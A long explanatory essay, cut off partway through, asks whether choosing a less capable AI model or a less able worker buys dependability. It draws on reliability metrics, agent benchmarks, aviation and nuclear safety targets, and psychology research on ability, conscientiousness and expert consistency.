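# Whether capability can be traded for guarantees, in people and in AI models

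## What capability, reliability and guarantee mean

People who depend on a worker or a machine often accept less capability in return for fewer surprises. A firm hires a steady bookkeeper over a brilliant one. A software team keeps using last year's AI model because it doesn't yet trust the new one, even though the new one does better on tests. Both choices assume that a simpler, less capable system is more dependable.

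Giving up capability sometimes does provide a guarantee. But the assumption that it will treats several things a buyer might want as one, and it is weakest for what buyers usually have in mind, a limit on how often the work comes out wrong. Choosing a weaker system does not by itself provide such a limit. A weaker system makes more mistakes on the same work, more or less by definition, and its weakness alone does not determine whether those mistakes fall where anyone could expect them. Whether this claim holds for real institutions and AI models is a matter of evidence, and stating it properly requires defining a few terms.

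### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best. Testers usually measure it by counting how many tasks the system solves, either on average or at least once in several tries. Reliability is how dependably the system does what it can do when someone repeats the task or rewords the request, or when a tool fails halfway through. Engineers define reliability more strictly, as dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions, with evidence to back it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this definition to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* and treat an average benchmark score as a measure of capability only.

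The difference between capability and reliability is clearest when a task is repeated. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, normally produce text by sampling from probabilities, so two runs on the same request can end differently. This hardly matters to a programmer with automatic tests, who needs only one working version out of ten. Researchers therefore score coding models by pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, as customer-service clerks for a shop or an airline. The agent has a policy document to follow, and a second language model plays the customer. If the agent refuses a customer a valid refund, its success in other runs doesn't help that customer. *τ-bench* therefore proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k tries succeed.

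If a tester runs each task n times and c of those runs succeed, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],$$

where the average runs over tasks. The first fraction is the share of possible k-run samples in which every run failed, and the second is the share in which every run succeeded. At k = 1 both measures equal the plain success rate. As k grows, pass@k can only rise or stay put, and pass^k can only fall or stay put.

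Two agents can both score 90% on a benchmark that reports averages but differ over repeated runs. Agent A has a 0.9 probability of success on every run of every task, and its runs are independent. Agent B always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Over eight runs of a task, A fails every time with probability 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million, so its pass@8, the probability of at least one success, is practically 1. Its probability of succeeding all eight times is 0.9⁸, about 0.43. B averages 0.90 across tasks on both measures because its result on each task is the same every time.

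| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | ≈ 1.00 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 divided by average success | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The ratio in the fourth row comes from *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of the customer-service test to Southeast Asian languages, which uses it over three runs to separate steadiness from ability. The last row follows *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. B gets full marks even for the task it never solves, because consistency means giving the same outcome on every repeat, right or wrong. A buyer who asks only for consistency may therefore get a system that is consistently wrong. Real models also show the gap between the columns. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026),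 a benchmark of elementary questions from Google DeepMind, found near-perfect scores over several tries alongside substantial inconsistency between them.

An institution can plan around B if somebody knows which of the ten tasks B fails. A manager can then send that task elsewhere, and B makes no errors on the rest. One trial of each task is enough to find out, because B never varies. A manager can't do the same with A, because every job has the same one-in-ten chance of failure, and a success yesterday is only weak evidence that A will succeed today.

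A is still useful. Over a thousand jobs it will get about a hundred wrong, give or take about ten, whatever the mix of work, so an insurer could price the risk. B succeeds 90% of the time only while the tenth task makes up a tenth of the workload. If a change in customers raises that share to half, B fails half the time. Where someone can easily spot a wrong result, A can try again, which raises its success rate to 99% with two tries and 99.9% with three, but B will still fail the tenth task. A is therefore probably the better hire for bulk work with a good check at the end, while B suits an institution that knows which tasks it will face and must get each one right the first time.

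It therefore matters a great deal whether anyone can tell the tenth task from the others, and one possible way is to use the system's own confidence. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Pan and colleagues point out that a system can do well on one and badly on the other. If A attaches "90% sure" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user sort right answers from wrong ones. B could do the same, and a user with no other way to recognise the tenth task would then get no benefit from B's advantage. A system that gives its right answers 60% confidence and its wrong ones 50% has the opposite fault. It is poorly calibrated, but a user who has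 noticed the pattern can avoid every error by acting only on answers above 55%.

### Guarantees of correctness and bounds on harm

A guarantee is a stated bound on error or harm, together with the conditions under which it holds. Pan and colleagues require any reliability claim to include a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools the claim covers) and documented evidence. They add that the evidence may no longer be valid when the operator changes the model, the prompt or a tool. This applies whether the new model is more or less capable, so a team that switches to a less capable model cannot assume that its earlier test results still apply.

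A correctness guarantee bounds how often the system gets its task wrong. A harm bound limits how much damage the system could do, whether or not it does its task well. Consider a cashier who needs a manager's key for any refund above fifty dollars. The cashier may misjudge every refund of the day, and the shop still knows the most that any one of them can cost. Pan and colleagues write risk as a product,

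$$R \approx P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

and the two kinds of promise act, roughly, on different factors. A correctness guarantee holds down the probability, while the refund limit holds down the severity. Weakness can supply a harm bound, since a system that is unable to do something cannot do it harmfully, and this probably explains a good part of the everyday assumption's appeal. It leaves open how often the system will botch the things it can still do.

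Guarantees also differ in whether they cover the average or the worst case. "At most one answer in ten is wrong" can be true of B's whole workload even if the customer who brings the tenth task gets a wrong answer every time. A worst-case bound has to hold for that customer too. The product above is an average, so it doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. An agent that loses ten dollars in every hundredth transaction has the same expected loss as one that loses a million dollars in every ten-millionth, ten cents a transaction, but few treasurers would treat them alike. Pan and colleagues think the second pattern is common in AI agents, where most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic.

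### Predicting behaviour and predicting success

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predictability as its own research field, describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does worse on more winding roads, another in thicker fog, and two fail in no pattern that a simple model could capture. The paper argues that, when averages are equal, the cars whose failures a passenger could foresee before setting out are preferable.

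Its measure of unpredictability is the smallest error that the best available forecaster of success can achieve with a fixed budget of data and computing. One way to score the forecaster is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on every run and nothing distinguishes the runs in advance. The best forecast is then p, and the expected error is p(1 − p). For Agent A the expected error is 0.09, and further study will not lower it. For Agent B it is zero if the forecaster can recognise the tenth task, and 0.09 if not.

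Under this formula, weakening a system can make it less predictable. The error is zero at p = 1, where the system always succeeds, and at p = 0, where it always fails. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a system that always fails is fully predictable, but such a system is useless. The error is highest at p = 0.5. Replacing A with weaker and weaker systems of the same sort therefore reduces predictability at every step until the success rate reaches 50%, and predictability does not return to A's level until the success rate has fallen to 10%.

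*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accepts that simple systems behave more predictably than complicated ones, but argues that their validity, meaning whether the outcome is correct, safe or otherwise good, is not necessarily easier to predict. Its example is a classifier that gives every item the same label. Anyone can predict the output, but predicting where it will be wrong requires knowing the right label for each item, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve. Similarly, if a clerk stamps every application "approved", finding the bad approvals means reading all the applications again.

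### The frontier, and two kinds of dial

Each available system is a point on a chart, with capability on one axis and the strength of the guarantee it can support on the other. The frontier is the set of points from which nobody can gain on one measure without giving something up on the other. Moving along the frontier means trading some capability for a stronger guarantee, or the reverse. Choosing a system inside the frontier is not a trade, because another available system is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

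Agent C, which succeeds with probability 0.7 on every task and every run, is inside the frontier. It averages 70% against A's 90%, its pass^8 is about 0.06 against 0.43, and its Brier error is 0.21 against 0.09. A buyer who settles for less capability may get an agent like C, which is also less reliable, instead of moving along the frontier towards safety as people usually assume.

A weaker system is sometimes more predictable than a stronger one, but not always. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites a contest of navigation agents in which a weaker entrant, Juohmaru, was much more predictable than a more accurate rival, Sparklemotion, so a buyer who weighed both qualities might reasonably prefer it. The same paper reports tests of four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on a data-formatting task. The largest got about 69% right and the smallest about 52%. The smallest was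 also the hardest to forecast. Its Brier error was 0.122, against 0.096 for the largest, when the forecast came from the model's own confidence, and 0.144 against 0.125 when a separate program made it. Part of that difference arises because success rates near one half are the hardest to forecast. Still, the smallest model was about seventeen points less accurate than the largest and no more predictable. These results come from old models and a single task, so they don't show how often a loss of capability brings no gain in predictability.

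A dial is a setting that trades performance for a guarantee in a known and repeatable way. The buyer might find one by switching to a weaker system, or by keeping the same system and limiting what it has to do, for instance by giving it fewer kinds of task or letting it decline hard cases.

The GPT-3 tests include an example of tighter conditions. A small separate program estimated GPT-3's chance of getting each item right before GPT-3 ran, and rejected any item with an estimated chance below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3 still handled nearly four-fifths of the items, and its accuracy on those was 69.2%, up from 55.2% on the full set, although its capability had not changed. The operator can raise the threshold to avoid more failures, but this also loses more correct answers.

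*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the region that remains after such filtering the validity envelope, which is the largest set of cases on which expected validity stays above a chosen floor and the forecaster's error stays below a chosen ceiling. Raising the floor shrinks the envelope. Replacing the system may shrink or enlarge it, because the new system will fail in different ways, and nobody knows whether those failures are easier to tolerate until someone tests it.

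### What safety-critical industries demand

The aviation and nuclear power industries express their guarantees as numbers. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliner manufacturers, ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity. A major failure, one that significantly reduces safety margins, may have an average probability on the order of one in 100,000 per flight hour. The figure is one in ten million for a hazardous failure and one in a billion for a catastrophic one, which normally means losing the aircraft.

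The last figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one per ten million flight hours for all such causes together. They then assumed that systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred separate ways and divided the ceiling equally, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA keeps the number because the resulting safety in service has been acceptable, but warns that meeting it is not enough. It also asks manufacturers to show that no single failure produces a catastrophe, which is a requirement on the system's structure that a low average failure rate cannot satisfy.

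For nuclear plants, the usual measure is the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024) cites objectives of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years for existing plants and one per 100,000 for future ones. Some countries treat such values as goals and others as strict limits. A fleet of 400 reactors that only just met the objective for existing plants would average one damaged core every 25 years.

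Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours through test flights, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers use analysis instead. They design the aircraft so that a catastrophe requires several failures at once, then check that those failures are independent. The assurance comes from how the parts are arranged, so no part has to be made less capable.

The FAA accepts that engineers may be able to test a simple system exhaustively if it performs few functions and has few links to the rest of the aircraft. This is possible because someone can list everything the system might do. For complex systems such testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, so manufacturers rely on disciplined development methods instead. An older or smaller language model scores lower than a new one, but it still accepts any sentence as input and runs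 on hundreds of millions of learned numbers or more. No tester could work through all its states either, so a buyer who chooses it gives up ability without making exhaustive testing possible.

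## Choosing a less capable AI model

A buyer who can't test every state of a model can still run it many times and tally the results. Researchers have done this with models of different sizes, prices and ages, and their main findings conflict. Some report that better models are more consistent, others that smaller ones are. Much of the conflict comes from what they counted. The more capable model generally does better if researchers count answers that are right every time, but the weaker one can do better if they count answers that stay the same, right or wrong, partly for arithmetical reasons.

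### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* is a good place to begin because nearly all the models it tested can do the tasks. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 such prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of a seed question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. A model attempts each prompt four times, without web search or code, and gets credit for a family only if all sixteen answers are right.

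The researchers ran 18 models, some of them frontier models (the strongest that a company sells) and others from the cheaper "fast" tier. On one score, a model gets credit for a family if it succeeds at least once, and the twelve models the researchers chose as representative all score between 98.5% and 100%. When the model has to succeed every time, the same twelve range from 18.6% to 92.4%. A buyer who saw only the first score would see almost no difference between the best and the worst of them.

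A model that gets most questions right can still end up at the bottom. Agent A from the previous section, with its 90% chance on every question, would get sixteen right in a row with probability 0.9¹⁶, about 18.5%. The same arithmetic applies to long jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. If every step has to succeed, a model that is right 98% of the time per step is more likely to succeed than fail on jobs of up to 34 steps. At 96% the limit is 16 steps, and at 90% it is six. Going from 98% to 90% therefore shortens the jobs a buyer can hand over by more than four-fifths, even though the drop looks modest on a benchmark.

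The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were spread evenly across all questions, it would get all 16 prompts right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. In that respect it is more like Agent B, and a buyer would want to know where those errors are.

Misperceived images account for 73% of all wrong answers the 18 models gave on the exam, though only 58% of the prompts contain an image. Rojas attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% to miscounting objects. A shop that uses one of these models to read typed orders therefore faces less risk of these errors than one that uses it to count boxes in photographs.

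Letting a model write out more reasoning before it answers helped far less with images than with text and symbol puzzles, probably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons carefully from the misreading. A buyer who chooses a weaker model and hopes to compensate with longer reasoning can expect this to work better for text than for images.

The way the exam's questions were selected probably makes weak models look worse than they would in ordinary use. A seed question qualified only if at least one model on a panel of five got it wrong at least once in four tries. The panel included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's budget models, so a question that only Flash-Lite missed could still get in. The bottom model's 18.6% is therefore a score on easy questions that at least one panel model had already missed.

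A buyer also cannot tell how steady a model is from the vendor's price list. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Faisal describes as Google's flagship, swept 80.5% of families, the lowest figure among the five leaders. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, finished ahead of it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 swept 73.7%.

Models can rank differently on different kinds of work. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests how well models interpret scientific images, with three runs of each of 161 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, getting all three runs right on 103 tasks, two more than its nearest rival. The benchmarking firm found that models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. The difference in consistency may be partly true by definition, because Carbon's headline score of 64% matches the share of tasks it got right in all three runs, so the ranking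 seems to reward repeated success. The similarity in tasks solved at least once is still a real finding, and it agrees with the exam in showing that models that look alike when one success is enough can differ a great deal when every run counts.

### Where smaller models look steadier

The best evidence on the other side comes from Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency formula appeared in the first section. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. They also used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web, open files and combine what it finds.

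Every model attempted every task five times. The team also gave the models five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations, made tools fail with a probability of one in five, and changed the format in which databases returned results. Each model rated its own confidence when it finished, and a language model checked the records for broken rules.

Where a model allowed it, the team set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing the next word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Repeated runs still differed. The chips that run a model round off their arithmetic, so results can depend on the order in which they add numbers, and that order can change with how many other requests they are handling. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is picked, and the rest of the text may then differ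 too. Ordinary use, with some randomness switched on, is probably less consistent than these results, as the paper warns.

Accuracy improved steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability, an average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. These results don't support choosing an older model, because the older models were less accurate and no more reliable overall.

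Larger models were generally better calibrated, coped better with rewording and faults, and broke fewer rules, but smaller models were often equally or more consistent. The comparison by size is approximate, because the paper sorts models into efficient, frontier and reasoning types and doesn't give their number of parameters (learned values). The types also mix models with different release dates. Gemini 3.5 Flash, classed as efficient, came out more than two years after GPT-4 Turbo, classed as frontier.

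The paper suggests that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, the team's own summary, gives the same explanation and concludes that making models bigger won't by itself fix the problem. The explanation is plausible, since a clerk who knows four ways to process a refund may choose a different one each day, unlike a clerk who knows only one.

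But having several routes to a solution matters to the customer only if some of them fail. The paper's consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, the path taken, and the resources used, such as time and money. For the path, it compares the mix of actions and their order. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the customer's identity and pays a refund, and on the next run checks identity first. The mix is identical and gets full marks. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three positions, so the order gets only one third. The agents in the study did much better on mix than on order. An auditor might care about the order, but a customer who gets the correct refund both times probably won't. Having more solution paths could therefore lower a large model's score for path consistency without making any of its answers worse.

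### How steady failure counts as consistency

The part of the score that concerns outcomes has a different problem. It averages over tasks the formula from the first section,

$$(2p-1)^2 = 1-4p(1-p),$$

which is symmetrical around a success rate p of one half, so a model that succeeds 5% of the time on every task gets 0.81, exactly the score of a model that succeeds 95% of the time. A model that succeeds 70% of the time gets 0.16. Imagine a vendor whose models improve from 5% to 50% and then to 95%. Measured consistency would fall from 0.81 to zero and climb back to 0.81, and anyone who looked only at the first half of that progress would report that capability destroys consistency.

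Using only five runs also makes the consistency score too high on average. An agent that tosses a coin on every task should score zero, but it can't get exactly half of five tosses right, so its expected score is 0.2. In general, the excess is 4p(1 − p)/5, where p is the chance of success on each task. This raises the 70% model's score from 0.16 to about 0.33 and the 5% model's from 0.81 to about 0.85, so the weaker model still looks far more consistent.

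The paper's appendix says that the measure separates unsteadiness from capability, and describes a calculation that would come closer to doing so. According to the appendix, the score compares each model's variation with the most that is possible "at a given accuracy level". The formula in the paper's list of metrics instead divides by 0.25, the most that is possible at any accuracy level. If a is a model's average success over all T tasks, the version in the appendix would be

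$$1-\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t(1-p_t)}{a(1-a)}.$$

This measures how much of the variation in results comes from which task the model was doing rather than from chance. A model scores zero if it is equally likely to succeed on every task, whether that likelihood is 5% or 70%, and gets the maximum score if it always solves the same tasks and always fails the others. According to the acknowledgements, four readers found a mistake in an earlier version of the outcome calculation, so the sentence in the appendix may be left over from that version.

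Another option, from the Southeast Asian adaptation of τ-bench, is to divide the chance of three successes in a row by the average success rate. The three measures can rank the same agents quite differently.

| Agent | (2p − 1)² | Version in the appendix | pass^3 divided by average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance on every task | 0.81 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 70% chance on every task | 0.16 | 0 | 0.49 |
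| Always solves the same 5% of tasks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always solves the same 70% of tasks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 5% agent looks five times as consistent as the 70% agent under the published formula. The two tie under the appendix's version, and the 70% agent looks about two hundred times better under the ratio. None of the three measures distinguishes the agents in the last two rows, although one does fourteen times as much useful work as the other. A buyer therefore needs the success rate alongside any consistency score.

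One of the paper's own results fits the suspicion that small models score well on consistency partly because they fail steadily. GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty. The team thought consistency might be lowest on the middle level, where a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, but it typically either rose or fell steadily as the questions got harder. The consistency formula can produce both patterns. Suppose a model has the same success rate on every question within a level. If a weak model's rate falls from 50% to 20% to 5% over the three levels, its consistency rises from 0 to 0.36 to 0.81, because it fails more dependably. If a strong model's rate falls from 95% to 80% to 60%, its consistency falls from 0.81 to 0.36 to 0.04. These rates are invented, and real models could show the same patterns for other reasons.

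Some small models may repeat their successes more consistently than larger models do. Researchers could test this by comparing small and large models only on tasks that both solve at least sometimes, or by reporting the chance of five successes in five attempts alongside the consistency score. Until then, the finding supports the claim that small models vary less, but not that they are more reliably right.

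The results that favour larger models are better supported, though to varying degrees. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. A model that falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 20% to 18%. The measure therefore doesn't penalise a model for low normal accuracy, yet larger models generally still scored higher.

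Rule-keeping is harder to separate from ability. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which both breaks a rule and fails the task, so a model that is better at arithmetic will automatically break fewer rules. The customer loses the money whether the error is counted as a broken rule or a failed task. Serious violations, such as exposing someone's personal data, were rare in the best models but did not disappear.

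### Two objections to measuring reliability separately

The paper's appendix answers the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, which always succeeds and can truthfully claim complete confidence. But they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, and that two equally accurate models can fail as differently as Agents A and B do.

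The reply is right about models of equal accuracy, but it goes too far in calling the objection "practically vacuous". By the paper's own formula, a model with average success a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.16 at 70% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Once a model succeeds more than half the time at a given kind of task, further gains in capability leave less room for inconsistency, well before the model is perfect. This effect weakens when the owner moves the model to harder work, as owners of improving models tend to do.

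The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ten ideas every morning is consistent but not very useful. The authors agree, and reply that users can weight each measure as they like or leave it out.

The study describes temperature as a dial between consistency and creativity, which is the kind of trade that buyers of smaller models want. Lowering it reduces randomness and makes a model's output more repeatable, so the owner doesn't have to switch to a weaker model. But this has limits. Models that ran at zero temperature were still noticeably inconsistent, and the reasoning models in the study, which were generally more reliable, don't let users set the temperature.

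### The 2024 warning about larger models

The belief that bigger models are less dependable owes much to *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues. They compared successive models in three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which an international group of researchers built in the open. The later models got more questions right, and "less reliable" in the title refers to how they handled the rest. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't handle, while larger models with more training in following instructions much more often gave plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers frequently missed errors on difficult questions.

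Whether that makes the older model a better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose that out of a hundred questions, an older model gets 40 right, gets 10 wrong and avoids 50, while a newer one gets 65 right, gets 30 wrong and avoids 5. The newer model gives 25 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. The older model is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it easily can in medicine or law.

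This is the strongest case in the research for choosing an older model, but the benefit to the buyer comes from the model's habit of not answering. A less capable model doesn't automatically have that habit, since it can guess at everything. The larger models in the study also had more training in following instructions, so size alone may not explain why they guessed more. A buyer who wants fewer guesses could try to get a capable model to decline more often, and would then keep its extra right answers.

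The *Nature* paper also looked for a level of difficulty low enough that a model made either no errors or only errors that people would catch, and found no such level for the larger models. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that this is still true two years later, though the best models now come close. Astra made at least one error in about one in thirteen families of questions that most people find easy. The human raters who checked the seed questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so a model can beat people on average and still have no level of difficulty at which success is guaranteed. The exam's questions were selected because models had failed them, so the results can't show how much everyday work is unsafe to give to a model.

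Later results are more favorable to large models in other respects. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

Errors in the benchmark caused some of the apparent overconfidence. A model that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and calibration improved when the team dropped the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks. Consistency did not reliably improve.

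Zhou and colleagues found that larger and more heavily trained models were steadier when people phrased the same question differently, though they remained unstable in places. The 2026 results also show larger models generally doing better with rewording, although some models still fail on a casual paraphrase. For a business whose customers write in their own words, this probably matters more than steadiness when a question is repeated word for word, because customers rarely send identical messages.

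### When the smaller model is the better buy

| What the testers measured | Which models did better | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Success on every run | The more capable, with exceptions within a vendor's range | *Humanity's First Exam*; Artificial Analysis |
| Accuracy under rewording and faults | Larger, generally | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Keeping to rules | Larger, generally | Rabanser and colleagues |
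| Calibration | Larger, generally | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Same behaviour on every run, right or wrong | Smaller, or no difference, in many cases | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Avoiding a question instead of answering it wrongly | Earlier and smaller | The 2024 *Nature* paper |

The smaller model may be the better choice in the last two rows. Consistency is worth some loss of capability when somebody must audit every step, or when unequal treatment is itself the harm. An airline that refuses a refund to one passenger and grants it to another with the same ticket may face a complaint even if its overall error rate is low. But refusing both is no improvement if both were owed refunds, so the buyer should first check that the consistent answer is correct.

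Price is often a good reason to choose a less capable model, separate from any question of guarantees. If a cheaper model succeeds every time on a firm's tasks, a more expensive model's extra ability is wasted there. The firm has to test this on its own work, because a model's reliability on one kind of task is a poor guide to its reliability on another. Princeton University reports that scores for the same agent varied substantially between two benchmarks.

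Testing also takes more runs than people tend to expect. A model with only a 55% chance of success on a task will still pass five times out of five about once in twenty, so five clean runs prove little about that task. If a model completes 300 randomly chosen jobs from a workload without failing, one can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1% of such jobs. This is a correctness guarantee in the sense of the first section, and it holds only for the same model, setup and mix of work. A large model that passed the same test would get the same guarantee.

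After a year of using a model, a team has records of thousands of jobs and knows roughly which ones go wrong. That is a sensible reason to trust the model and be slow to replace it, but the team can collect the same records for a new model by running the two side by side for a while. A team that goes back to an old model it has never used gets a less capable model without those records.

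## Choosing a less able person

A firm can run a model three hundred times before buying it, but it can't do that with a job candidate. Employers who choose a steady, less able worker over a brilliant one rely on the belief that brilliant people are seldom steady. Psychologists have measured both traits and found little support for this belief, since less able people are, if anything, slightly less steady.

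### Steadiness from one moment to the next

The most direct evidence comes from reaction-time tests, in which people press a key as soon as they recognise something on a screen, often hundreds of times. Researchers sort each person's times from fastest to slowest, commonly into fifths, and check how strongly each group correlates with intelligence. The slowest times usually correlate with it most strongly, which psychologists call the worst performance rule.

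*A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* (Schubert, 2019) pooled the research, and *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?* (Welhaf, Smeekens and colleagues, 2020) lists the resulting correlations. A correlation of 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse relation, so the negative figures below mean that more intelligent people tended to take less time. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the faster, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

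| Response times | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval | More intelligent person is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | −0.18 | −0.27 to −0.08 | 56% |
| Average | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 | 59% |
| Slowest | −0.33 | −0.41 to −0.24 | 61% |

An employer couldn't pick out a steady person with odds of 61%. Still, the pattern goes against the everyday belief, because ability matters least to people's best responses and most to their worst. *A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)* attributes this to lapses of attention. A less able person who is paying attention when the signal appears can respond as fast as anyone, but tends to lose more time when their attention has drifted.

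Schubert suggested renaming the worst performance rule the "not-best performance" rule, because the correlation with intelligence grows more between the fastest and average times than between the average and slowest. Welhaf and colleagues tested this with data from about 500 students. Researchers had interrupted the students at unpredictable moments to ask what they were thinking about. Mind-wandering correlated most strongly with the slowest times, as the original rule predicts. Working memory capacity, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, correlated about equally with the average and slowest times. Under either version of the rule, the less able person isn't the steadier one.

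Some managers worry that a clever person will get bored with routine work and stop paying attention. In one dull task, the students had to press the space bar for names of animals but not for vegetables, 675 times. Students with higher working memory capacity didn't seem to have stopped paying attention. Their fastest presses were slower than other students', probably because extremely fast presses come from habit. But the sessions lasted two hours, so they are weak evidence about the effect of years of dull work.

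Slow responses are also not the same as mistakes. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* describes memory tests that come closest to evidence about quality. The fewest words a person recalled from any list correlated more strongly with IQ than the most words that person recalled.

### What employers select when they want someone dependable

At work, too, ability helps a little. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) puts the correlation between the two at 0.22 in data from this century. Schmidt and Hunter's well-known estimate from 1998 was 0.51, and a 2022 reanalysis of twentieth-century data reduced it to 0.31. Researchers disagree partly about how to correct for the fact that firms can measure performance only in people they hired. By the same conversion as before, the more able of two workers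 performs better 57% of the time at a correlation of 0.22 and 67% of the time at 0.51. Even the lowest estimate gives no reason to expect better work from the less able candidate.

When employers say "dependable", they usually mean conscientious. The University of Toronto's *Being conscientious is one of the strongest predictors of success* defines conscientiousness as being hard-working, orderly, responsible to others, self-controlled and rule-abiding. It is one of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2021) combined 54 meta-analyses covering more than 550,000 people and found that, of the five, conscientiousness had the strongest link to performance, with a correlation of 0.19. That is about as weak as the link with ability. It may be even weaker for job performance, where Kepes and McDaniel argue in *The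 Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance* that the published estimates are too high.

A firm doesn't get conscientiousness by hiring a less able person, but hiring practices can make it look as if it does. Suppose half of all applicants are bright and half are diligent, the two traits are unrelated, and a firm hires everyone who has at least one of them. Half of its bright employees will be diligent, but all of the others will be, because the firm rejected everyone who was neither. A manager there would correctly notice that the less bright staff are more diligent, but would be wrong to expect the same of people outside the firm.

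Personality matters less to safety than the workplace does. *A Meta-Analysis Of Personality And Workplace Safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) found that unsafe behaviour was less common among agreeable and conscientious people and more common among extraverted and neurotic people. Agreeableness explained more than any other trait, but safety climate, meaning workers' perceptions of how their workplace treats safety, accounted for most of the explained variation. An employer who wants fewer unsafe acts may therefore gain more by changing the workplace than by hiring different people, although part of the link with climate may arise because careful workers judge their workplace more favourably. The paper compared personality with climate, so it doesn't settle whether abler workers have fewer accidents.

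### Experts judging the same case twice

Pathology is a good field for testing how consistent skilled workers are, because a researcher can give pathologists the same slide again months later. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues did this with biopsies of moles and melanomas in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017). The idea came from a biopsy of Elmore's own skin, for which three pathologists gave three different diagnoses, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma.

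In the study, 118 pathologists read a set of slides twice, at least eight months apart, without knowing that the slides were the same. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes by severity. Overall, the pathologists gave a slide the same class again 67% of the time.

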